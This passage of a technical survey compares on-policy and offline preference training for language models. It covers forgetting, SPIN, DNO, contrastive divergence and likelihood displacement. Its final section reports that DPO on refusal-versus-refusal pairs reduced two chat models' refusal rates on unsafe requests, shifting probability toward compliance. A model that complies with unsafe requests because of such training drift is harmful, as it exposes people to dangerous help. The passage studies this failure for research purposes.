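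*Back to Basics* (2024) used learned rewards to compare RAFT with RLOO, the form of REINFORCE that measures each response against the average of the others, in three combinations of dataset and model. Both methods sampled the same number of fresh responses per prompt. RLOO's win rate was 2 to 10 points higher with two responses per prompt and 1 to 5 points higher with four. RLOO also earned more reward throughout training, so RAFT did not show the early lead seen in mathematics.

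The gap between RLOO and RAFT may overstate the value of the negative gradient, because the two methods also weight samples differently. With two samples, RLOO's update grows with the difference in their rewards, while RAFT gives the higher-reward sample the same weight regardless of the difference. Weighting that sample by the reward difference, without lowering the probability of the other, would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the negative gradient.

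## Experiments that measure forgetting instead of reward

A model that learns a new task can get worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a chatbot trained on chemistry questions might get worse at writing code or refusing dangerous requests. On-policy training usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed fresh samples and the negative gradient as causes of this difference, as they have for the gains in reward.

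### The two-by-two test

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on chemistry questions with one method from each cell of the grid. They measured forgetting as the drop in score on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code, among other things. More aggressive training tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so they ran each method with many settings and compared the best trade-offs it could reach:

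| Method | Responses | Negative gradient | Forgetting at a given accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fresh | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Fresh | No | Low, similar to GRPO |
| SimPO | Stored | Yes | High, similar to SFT |
| SFT | Stored | No | High |

They concluded that on-policy data prevents forgetting and that the negative gradient isn't the critical factor.

This experiment covered one task on one small model, and the zero-mean identity already implies that the first two rows should agree. Each prompt had 64 sampled responses, so there was little noise to make the two methods differ.

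The SimPO row is more informative because a negative gradient on stored data does change the average direction. But SimPO's correct answers came from GPT-4o and its incorrect ones from another external model, so training lowered the probability of text that the model would rarely write. That is different from lowering the probability of the model's own mistakes, which no run tried with stored data.

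Unfamiliar text may cause forgetting even when it is correct. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple linear classifier to give a possible reason. Supervised training also fits the style of the demonstrations, which can shift the model's decisions on earlier tasks.

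### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. They took a small network that had learned to classify both clothing and handwritten digits, and trained it further only on whether digits were odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so the network could succeed in many ways.

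$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, measured on the digits, was the best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), while no measure of weight change explained more than 58%. In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. This method involves no sampling during training and no negative gradient, so neither is necessary for low forgetting if the stored labels are close enough to the network's original predictions.

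Their theorem explains why on-policy training might find such solutions by itself. With rewards of 0 and 1, training amounts to keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|S)\big) - \log \pi(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, so the closest $q$ is $\pi(\cdot|S)$, the policy's own distribution over correct responses. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeating the two steps leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof requires a simpler family of policies than neural networks.

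The earlier responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If A is wrong and the others are right, the closest correct policy is (0, 0.75, 0.25), at a divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy. Training on a stored dataset in which the answer is always C would lead to a divergence of 2.30.

The theorem also requires the errors in the fitting steps to have a finite sum, a condition that ordinary gradient steps can violate. With a separate logit for each response, a small step on the expected reward raises B's logit three times as far as C's. By the time A has fallen to 10%, B is about eight times as likely as C, up from three times at the start. Even if B ended up with all the probability, the divergence would be only 1.20. On-policy training therefore stays fairly close to the start in this example without finding the closest solution, and this argument doesn't depend on negative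 coefficients.

The link between divergence and forgetting looks weaker in other studies. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own earlier answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, moved it by a KL of 3.0, and it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. Training it on a larger model's answers moved it three times as far, but it lost 11.9 points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model forgot less than an SFT model, although it had moved further in KL.

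### Old and new modes

Chen and colleagues also asked why a mode-seeking method should preserve old skills, when one might expect it to abandon the old mode for the new one. They simulated the problem with bell curves on a line. The target had an old mode at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode at 3.5, with the rest. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much its overlap with the old mode had fallen.

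| Policy | Loss of old mode, forward KL | Loss of old mode, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, starting near the old mode | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two bell curves, one near the old mode and one at 0.5 | 0.12 | Almost none |

When the policy had one curve, it had to leave the old mode to reach the new one, and forward KL kept slightly more of the old mode by stretching the curve. When the policy had two curves, reverse KL could move the spare one to the new mode, while forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new data. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-curve case. They attribute the low forgetting to mode-seeking, which they trace to on-policy data rather than to a negative gradient.

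The second result depends on the settings. Training with forward KL failed to learn the task at the learning rate used for reverse KL, and reached the new mode only at 15 times that rate. Training with reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new mode was further from the spare curve.

A deeper problem is that the old mode may survive because the target includes it, rather than because of the direction of the divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that, in the two-mode case, forward KL on new data alone drives the old mode's weight to zero, while reverse KL towards a target containing both modes preserves it. If the modes don't overlap and the policy gives the old one a weight of $\beta$, the forward KL from the new data is at least $\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$, which is 1.39 at $\beta = 0.75$ and falls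 to zero only when the old mode has gone. Changing the target reverses both results. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the old mode, forward KL keeps the old mode's weight at exactly $\lambda$. Reverse KL towards the new mode alone would be infinite for any positive $\beta$, so it would offer the old mode no protection.

In language-model training, the old behaviour enters the target through the KL penalty. But when Chen and colleagues removed that penalty from GRPO, the trade-off between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. The two-curve simulation also has no prompts, whereas a language model mostly uses its old skills on prompts unlike those in the new task. On such prompts, training can damage those skills only through shared weights, which the simulation leaves out.

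### REINFORCE without a baseline

Chen and colleagues' other ablation comes closer to a test of the negative gradient, although they present it as a test of the advantage. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE using raw rewards. Because the rewards were 0 and 1, the reward term in REINFORCE was positive-only, as in 1–0 REINFORCE. The SFT model learned from correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points:

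| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

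In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Neither RL method caused any real forgetting on Countdown or MMLU. On IFEval, REINFORCE caused somewhat more forgetting than GRPO and less learning. The table supports the result of the two-by-two test on more tasks and larger models, since removing the negative coefficients left forgetting far below the SFT level in nearly every row.

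GRPO, however, gained more than REINFORCE in all six rows, by 53 points in one of them. The negative gradient may have contributed to this difference, but GRPO also has less noisy updates and weights prompts differently. A method that learns little can avoid forgetting simply because it barely changes the model.

### How much is due to the training settings

Chen and colleagues tested how fresh the samples need to be. In Self-SFT, the starting model answers every prompt five times before training, then learns from its correct answers. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU this way, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem suggests Self-SFT should cause little forgetting, because those correct answers come from the closest correct distribution. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch,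 supervised training reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, although it used only positive examples and the samples were only roughly fresh.

The failure of Self-SFT suggests that the optimisation matters as well as the data. Lowering its learning rate reduced forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found that this also reduced the gain, even when they trained for more epochs.

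In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the worst case of SFT forgetting in Chen and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen 2.5 7B, a gentler setting scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on the old ones.

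On-policy training kept some advantage in these experiments, which compared SFT with *self-distillation fine-tuning*, an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and learns to match the token probabilities of a copy that has seen an expert's answer. After both methods were tuned for learning and retention together, they performed similarly on science and tool use. SFT gained 23.3 points on bar-exam questions and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

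Joshi and colleagues didn't repeat the two-by-two test. This criticism applies less to that test because Shenfeld and colleagues compared many settings of each method. But the lowest learning rate they tried for SFT and SimPO was $10^{-5}$, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

### What Lai and colleagues claim

Shenfeld and colleagues present their result as contradicting Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who they say credit negative examples. But Lai, Zhao and colleagues make a different claim in their paper, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*.

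Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven image-question tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT, 2.3 with GRPO and 2.1 with RLOO. They attribute the difference to the variance of the reward, so their explanation concerns the size of the updates rather than their sign. Their theorem relates the amount an RL update is expected to interfere with earlier tasks to the amount expected from an SFT update, multiplied by this variance, plus an error term. If rewards are 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 on a prompt the model solves half the time, 0.09 on one it solves 90% of the time, and zero on one it always or never solves.

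The theorem assumes an advantage equal to the reward minus a baseline, so it doesn't fit GRPO well. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance factor on prompts where the rewards differ. The protection remains only on prompts where all the rewards are equal, because GRPO makes no update there. That is closer to the later conference abstract for *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, where the explanation is a "selective update mechanism".

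Chen and colleagues more accurately read Lai and colleagues as crediting a form of advantage estimation, and Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results count against that explanation. But Lai and colleagues never removed the negative coefficients, so their experiments are not evidence for or against the negative gradient. They also gave SFT a learning rate ten times that of the RL methods, and Joshi and colleagues' findings suggest that this may account for part of the forgetting.

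Clipping is another possible explanation. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports robot-control experiments in which PPO kept earlier skills with clipping and lost them without it, much as SFT did. But clipping can't be the general explanation, because it never took effect in the GRPO runs by Chen and colleagues, who updated the model immediately after sampling.

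### Forgetting and gains can have different causes

Even if fresh sampling fully explained the low forgetting, the negative gradient could still explain much of the gain in reward. *Aletheia* (2026) tested the two properties separately while training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code, but measured only task performance. A partly on-policy version of GRPO, which kept the negative examples, beat fully on-policy RAFT, which discards them, at every model size. RAFT in turn beat supervised training on stored correct responses, so fresh sampling helped even without negative examples, but RAFT's lead shrank from 13.6% to 8.6% as the models grew.

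## Experiments that use the model's own responses as the rejected examples

Some methods sample only the rejected half of each pair from the current model. The chosen responses come from people or a stronger model and stay fixed. The on-policy samples are therefore the responses whose probability the negative gradient lowers. If lowering the probability of text works best when the model currently produces that text, these methods should do better than both imitating the chosen responses and using the same loss with rejected responses from elsewhere. *MACPO* (2024) similarly pairs unfamiliar good behaviour with familiar bad behaviour, although its bad examples come from a copy of the model tuned to misbehave.

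### SPIN, round by round

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs an SFT dataset but no preference judgements. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt. Training treats the dataset's response $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected. The loss is DPO's, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

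The trained model then becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, writes new rejected responses and serves as the next reference. If its distribution ever matches the data, nothing distinguishes the two responses in a pair on average, and no change to the model lowers the loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues proved that this is where training stops, and that if each round minimises the loss exactly,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

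They conclude that the process converges to the data, but the formula implies this only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Suppose 60% of the dataset's responses open with a greeting and 50% of the model's do. With $\lambda = 1$, one round brings the model to exactly 60%. With $\lambda = 5$ it reaches 52%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it overshoots to 98%. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the data's by $1 - 1/\lambda$. Chen, Deng and colleagues used 0.1 in most rounds, which would multiply the gap by −9 if training reached the minimum of the loss, so their runs must have stopped well short of it.

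They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already learned from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues written by OpenAI models, and applied SPIN to 50,000 of the same prompts. The average covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K:

| Model | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 58.1 | 26.8 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 |
| SPIN, first round | 60.8 | 35.1 |
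| SPIN, second round | 62.1 | 35.8 |
| SPIN, third round | 63.0 | 38.1 |
| SPIN, fourth round | 63.2 | 39.0 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 |

SPIN improved the model using responses that gave no improvement under further SFT, so the rejected samples seem to have mattered. But the two runs also differed in other ways, since the extra SFT epoch covered all 200,000 examples while SPIN made two passes over a quarter of them.

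Training longer within the first round did not match the second round's result, which suggests that fresh rejected samples help. But the second round also reset the reference policy, which lets the model move further, and doubled the data by keeping the first round's pairs.

The gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the fourth, as one would expect of a model approaching its target. Part of the slowdown may come from settings that change the model less, because Chen, Deng and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ to 5 in the last. They acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits how much the method can improve the model. Training the final model with DPO on the GPT-4-rated pairs, which contain new information, raised its average to 64.1.

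### What the rejected samples add to imitation

At the start of each round, the model and the reference policy are identical, so every pair has the same weight. The gradients of the rejected responses then cancel on average, as in Pan and colleagues' analysis of DPO with fresh rejected responses. The first update is therefore a noisy SFT step on the dataset's responses.

The rejected term matters once the policy moves away from $\pi_t$. As in the earlier example about response length, imitation stops changing the model once it matches the data, which here means greeting 60% of the time. The contrastive loss stops pushing the policy only because the weight $\sigma(-\lambda M)$ fades, which is why Chen, Deng and colleagues chose a logistic loss over a linear one.

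SPIN uses the model's earlier responses as rejected samples, so its loss rewards any feature that helps distinguish the dataset's responses from them. Training therefore exaggerates those features, which could be better reasoning but could equally be a greeting, a typical length or a formatting habit.

### When the model's own response is better

SPIN also rejects every response the model writes, including the good ones. Rosset and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, tested what happens when a judge decides instead. Their model, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, wrote five responses to each prompt in three rounds, each with new prompts. GPT-4 Turbo supplied a sixth response and rated all six. DNO, their method, trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differ clearly, whoever wrote the better response. DNO-Restrictive keeps only the pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's response won. The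 figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Rejected responses | Win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's responses | None | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Offline DPO | Stored, from other models | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| SPIN | All of the model's own | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| DNO-Restrictive | The model's own, if rated clearly worse | 19.2 | 21.6 |
| DNO | Any rated clearly worse | 25.0 | 22.6 |

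SFT and SPIN both learned from GPT-4 Turbo's responses, so comparing the first and third rows comes close to isolating the effect of using the model's own responses as the rejected examples. SPIN scored 4.6 points higher after the length correction, though the SFT run's lower learning rate may account for some of that difference. SPIN still did worse than offline DPO, so taking the rejected responses from the current model did not make up for the lack of a judge.

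By the last round, the model's response had beaten GPT-4 Turbo's in 64% of DNO's new pairs. SPIN would have trained the model against all of those winning responses. In the same round of DNO-Restrictive, only 9,900 pairs qualified under the judge's ratings, whereas SPIN's rule would have created about 100,000. SPIN also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 63.5% to 44.8%, while DNO lowered it to 54.2%. In the original SPIN experiment, by contrast, a model that started at 27% improved.

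With a judge, the rejected responses are also no longer plain samples from the policy, so even at the first update their gradients don't cancel, and they carry information about quality.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using GPT-4o as teacher, judge and opponent. After the length correction, the full DNO rule won 43.9% of comparisons with GPT-4o, SPIN's rule won 35.2% and the untrained model won 31.7%. Against an older GPT-4, the gap between the two rules was 19 points. Without the correction, SPIN's rule did as well or slightly better against both opponents. The DNO model's responses were also two-thirds longer, so its advantage depends entirely on how well the correction works for unusually long text. Each figure comes from a single run.

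Rosset and colleagues also tried training the original model once on all three rounds of DNO pairs, shuffled together. The resulting model had a length-corrected win rate of 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for the model trained round by round. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay experiment, in which pairs helped much less when the policy trained on them out of order.

### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

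*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method for making a model write like a particular person from fewer than ten examples. The goal is to exaggerate the person's style, which would be a fault in a general chatbot. After a short stage of SFT on the examples, the model writes many responses to the same prompts, and training treats the person's text as better than all of them. About 70% of the pairs compare an example with a response from the current model, and 20% compare an example with a response from an earlier checkpoint. The remaining 10% treat a later checkpoint's response as better than an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model is improving.

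DITTO keeps the SFT model as its reference policy throughout. By the time it draws new samples, the policy has moved away from the reference, so the pairs no longer have equal weights. A rejected response gets more weight if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference. The rejected term therefore partly pulls the policy back towards the reference, which may help limit overfitting when there are so few examples.

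On Mistral 7B, DITTO's win rate was on average 11 points above that of SFT and 20 points above that of SPIN, so SPIN did about nine points worse than SFT. SPIN lacks both a fixed reference model and comparisons between checkpoints, which Shaikh and colleagues found important with so little data.

*Negating Negatives* (2024) reverses the roles, taking rejected responses from human-labelled data and contrasting them with text that the model writes. In one ablation of the DPO loss, the first 200 training steps used only the term that pushes down the rejected responses, and the positive term was then restored. The paper suggests that removing the positive examples may have substantially limited what the model could learn about quality.

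### Choosing which responses to reject

If a developer has several bad responses to a prompt, which one should training push down? Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive an answer from maximum likelihood. They define a distribution

$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\,\mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the candidates for rejection. The gradient of $-\log p_\theta(y_w)$ is

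$$-\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The second term comes from the constant $Z_\theta$ and is impractical to compute because it averages over every possible response. Estimating $Z_\theta$ from the chosen response and one rejected response gives exactly the DPO loss. On this account, the rejected response is included as a sample that helps to measure how much probability lies on responses other than the chosen one, not because it is bad.

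The account also explains SPIN's formula. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy, fitting $p_\theta$ to the data gives the same result as an exact round of SPIN, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. When $\beta = 1$, $p_\theta$ is the policy itself, the second term is zero, and the rejected samples only add noise to supervised fine-tuning.

Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that, because the average runs over $p_\theta$, training should mostly reject responses that are likely under $p_\theta$. The 2026 conference version describes these *hard negatives* as those the current policy has most difficulty distinguishing. Their method, MC-PO, picks a candidate with probability proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. All candidates are equally likely to be picked at the start of training, and the method later favours those whose probability has risen relative to the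 reference. *HPS* (2025) proposes a similar rule that favours bad responses resembling the chosen one.

MC-PO was tested on a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt, written by different models. The top response was always the chosen one, so only the choice of rejected response varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, MC-PO had win rates of 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.7% and 60.3% for DPO with a randomly selected rejected response. The AlpacaEval 2 difference is within the variation between DPO's three runs. Always using the candidate with the lowest weight as the rejected response did worse and gave less stable results.

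A rejected response can also be too similar to the chosen one. When Chen, Liu and colleagues made each rejected response by swapping two tokens in the chosen one, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1%. Gradient entanglement would explain this, since the two responses shared nearly all their wording. When the swapped copies were mixed in with ordinary candidates, MC-PO's win rate was 29.0%, compared with 23.6% when the rejected response was picked at random.

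They offer the same theory as an explanation of the on-policy advantage, because their estimate of the second term is unbiased if the *chosen* response is a sample from $p_\theta$. But then the two terms of the gradient would cancel on average, and the model would learn nothing. The useful signal must come from the judge's choice of the best sample, and a response selected this way no longer follows the distribution $p_\theta$, so the proof doesn't apply.

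### Plausible mistakes from another model

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, came closest to replacing a model's own mistakes with another model's while keeping everything else the same. They trained three models on mathematics with GRPO, then applied DPO with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. The rejected responses were either wrong solutions from ordinary rejection sampling or *plausible negatives* from a separate model.

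To build that separate model, they ran GRPO on a Qwen model with the reward reversed. A wrong answer earned the most if it was properly formatted and its reasoning looked convincing to a reward model and a judge. These are averages of the seven benchmark scores they report:

| Model | After GRPO | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with plausible negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
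| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible negatives scored higher than training on ordinary mistakes for every model, by 0.9 to 5 points, but improved on GRPO by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03 points over RL-trained models, but that figure matches the improvement over a different baseline, supervised training on wrong solutions.

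Two ablations by Di and colleagues, which applied DPO directly to the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are relevant to SPIN's weaknesses. The model averaged 33.3 on five mathematics benchmarks before training and 34.5 after DPO with plausible negatives. The average fell to 27.0 when the rejected solutions no longer had to be wrong, which shows that rejecting good responses can do serious damage. It fell to 31.5 when they dropped the formatting requirement instead. Without that requirement, a model can recognize the rejected solutions by their layout and learn no mathematics.

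### Distillation with a weaker model's text

In *on-policy distillation*, a stronger teacher model takes the place of the judge. The student writes a response, and the update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

so tokens that are more likely under the student than under the teacher become less likely. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, replaced the student's responses with those of a smaller, weaker model and left the coefficients alone. The teacher usually gives the weaker model's tokens a lower probability than the student does, so the average coefficient is negative. Because the text no longer comes from the student, that downward push does not cancel.

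Qwen3-1.7B, trained with thinking mode off and entirely on text from Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 56.3 on mathematics, compared with 48.3 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 35.7 before training. Its code score rose from 27.2 to 31.1 and its science score from 37.2 to 41.5. In thinking mode, the gain over ordinary distillation was smaller, at 2.0 points across all 13 benchmarks.

Training on older text from a weaker model therefore worked better than training on the student's own text. We wouldn't expect this if the gains came from fresh sampling or from using mistakes familiar to the student. The training signal was still partly up to date, because each coefficient was recalculated as the student changed. Training also raised the probability of some of the weaker model's tokens, and no run removed the negative coefficients, so the gain can't be credited to lowering token probabilities alone.

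Hwang and colleagues found that, among responses from other models, only those from a weaker model helped when used as the rejected examples. Responses from larger Qwen models, including the teacher, gave worse results than the student's own. In thinking mode, they also tried making the student write badly on purpose. Sampling at a high temperature raised the average by 0.9 points, and asking for elementary-school-level solutions raised it by 1.0, but removing three of the network's layers lowered it by 0.8. Text from the weaker model raised it by 3.4.

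## Measurements of probabilities and gradients during training

To check whether a negative gradient works by concentrating probability on good responses, a researcher has to save the model at intervals during training and measure which responses have gained probability, since final scores can't show this. Tajwar et al. and Tang et al. tracked the probabilities of responses in stored pairs and found that contrastive training can make even the chosen responses less likely. Their curves don't show which responses gained probability instead.

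### Where the probability went in offline DPO

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, went looking for it. They start from a formula for how one gradient step on an example $x_u$ changes the model's predictions on another example $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot|x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

$G$, $K$ and $A$ are the gap, similarity and softmax factors in Ren's later work. For DPO, the formula has two such terms with opposite signs, one for each response in the pair. It predicts that raising or lowering the probability of one response moves the probabilities of similar responses in the same direction.

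The experiment used Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 stored preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, it also included prepared responses that never appeared in training, such as paraphrases of both members of the pair and random strings of words. Under DPO, the rejected response lost probability faster than its paraphrases, which lost probability faster than paraphrases of the chosen response. But every kind of prepared response became less likely.

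The probability gains went to the tokens that the model already ranked first. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For a 100-token response, that would raise the average top token's probability from about 0.32 to 0.53. They call this the *squeezing effect* and suggest that it explains why models trained for too long with DPO repeat phrases. Many of the top tokens probably match the chosen response, so part of the rise may come from the half of the loss that raises the chosen response's probability. Eight epochs is also much longer than most DPO runs.

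Ren and Sutherland predict less squeezing with on-policy pairs because squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is unlikely. They offer this as a reason why on-policy DPO does better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a related argument for models that take images as input. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", because DPO's fading weight doesn't fully suppress their gradient.

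The measurements above come from stored pairs, but one further experiment imitates the on-policy case. Ren and Sutherland added the rejected responses to the SFT stage, so that they were likely by the time DPO began pushing them down. The top tokens then lost probability at the start of DPO and gained it more slowly afterwards. Two judge models compared the result with the ordinary pipeline after the same amount of DPO:

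| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge (%) | Win rate, Claude as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Training on bad responses made the model slightly worse, but DPO then improved it by more than it had lost. Less concentration was associated with better answers, the opposite of what the mode-seeking hypothesis predicts. However, the judges disagree about the size of the gain, and the extra SFT data also changed the reference policy.

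However, Ren and Sutherland cite on-policy experiments on machine translation by Choshen and colleagues (2020), in which shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −0.5 and 0.5 made the model's distribution more peaked. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, by contrast, entropy fell fastest without negative coefficients. By the zero-mean identity, both results must depend on finite samples or on details of the training.

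### Pairs that are too similar

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. The paper calls the displacement benign if the lost probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier explanations had blamed long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by running DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

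| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

None of this could happen if each word's logit were a separate parameter. In a real model, the logit of a word $z$ is the inner product of $W_z$, a fixed-length vector for that word, and $h$, a hidden vector that summarises the prompt. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes every other word's logit too.

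Suppose that each word's vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by $2 - 3 = -1$. The logits change by −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The margin of "No" over "Never" grows as intended, but the model has mainly learned to be less negative. Probability here shifts toward words whose vectors align with the difference between the two responses, so it can go to a word that wasn't a mode before training.

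For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses. The expression has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for gradient entanglement, but it uses hidden vectors in place of gradients and so takes much less computation. In tests on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

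In their main experiment, they tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had shifted probability from one style of refusal to compliance, much as it had from "No" to "Yes".

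Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. Human-labelled pairs written by a range of other models caused no displacement.

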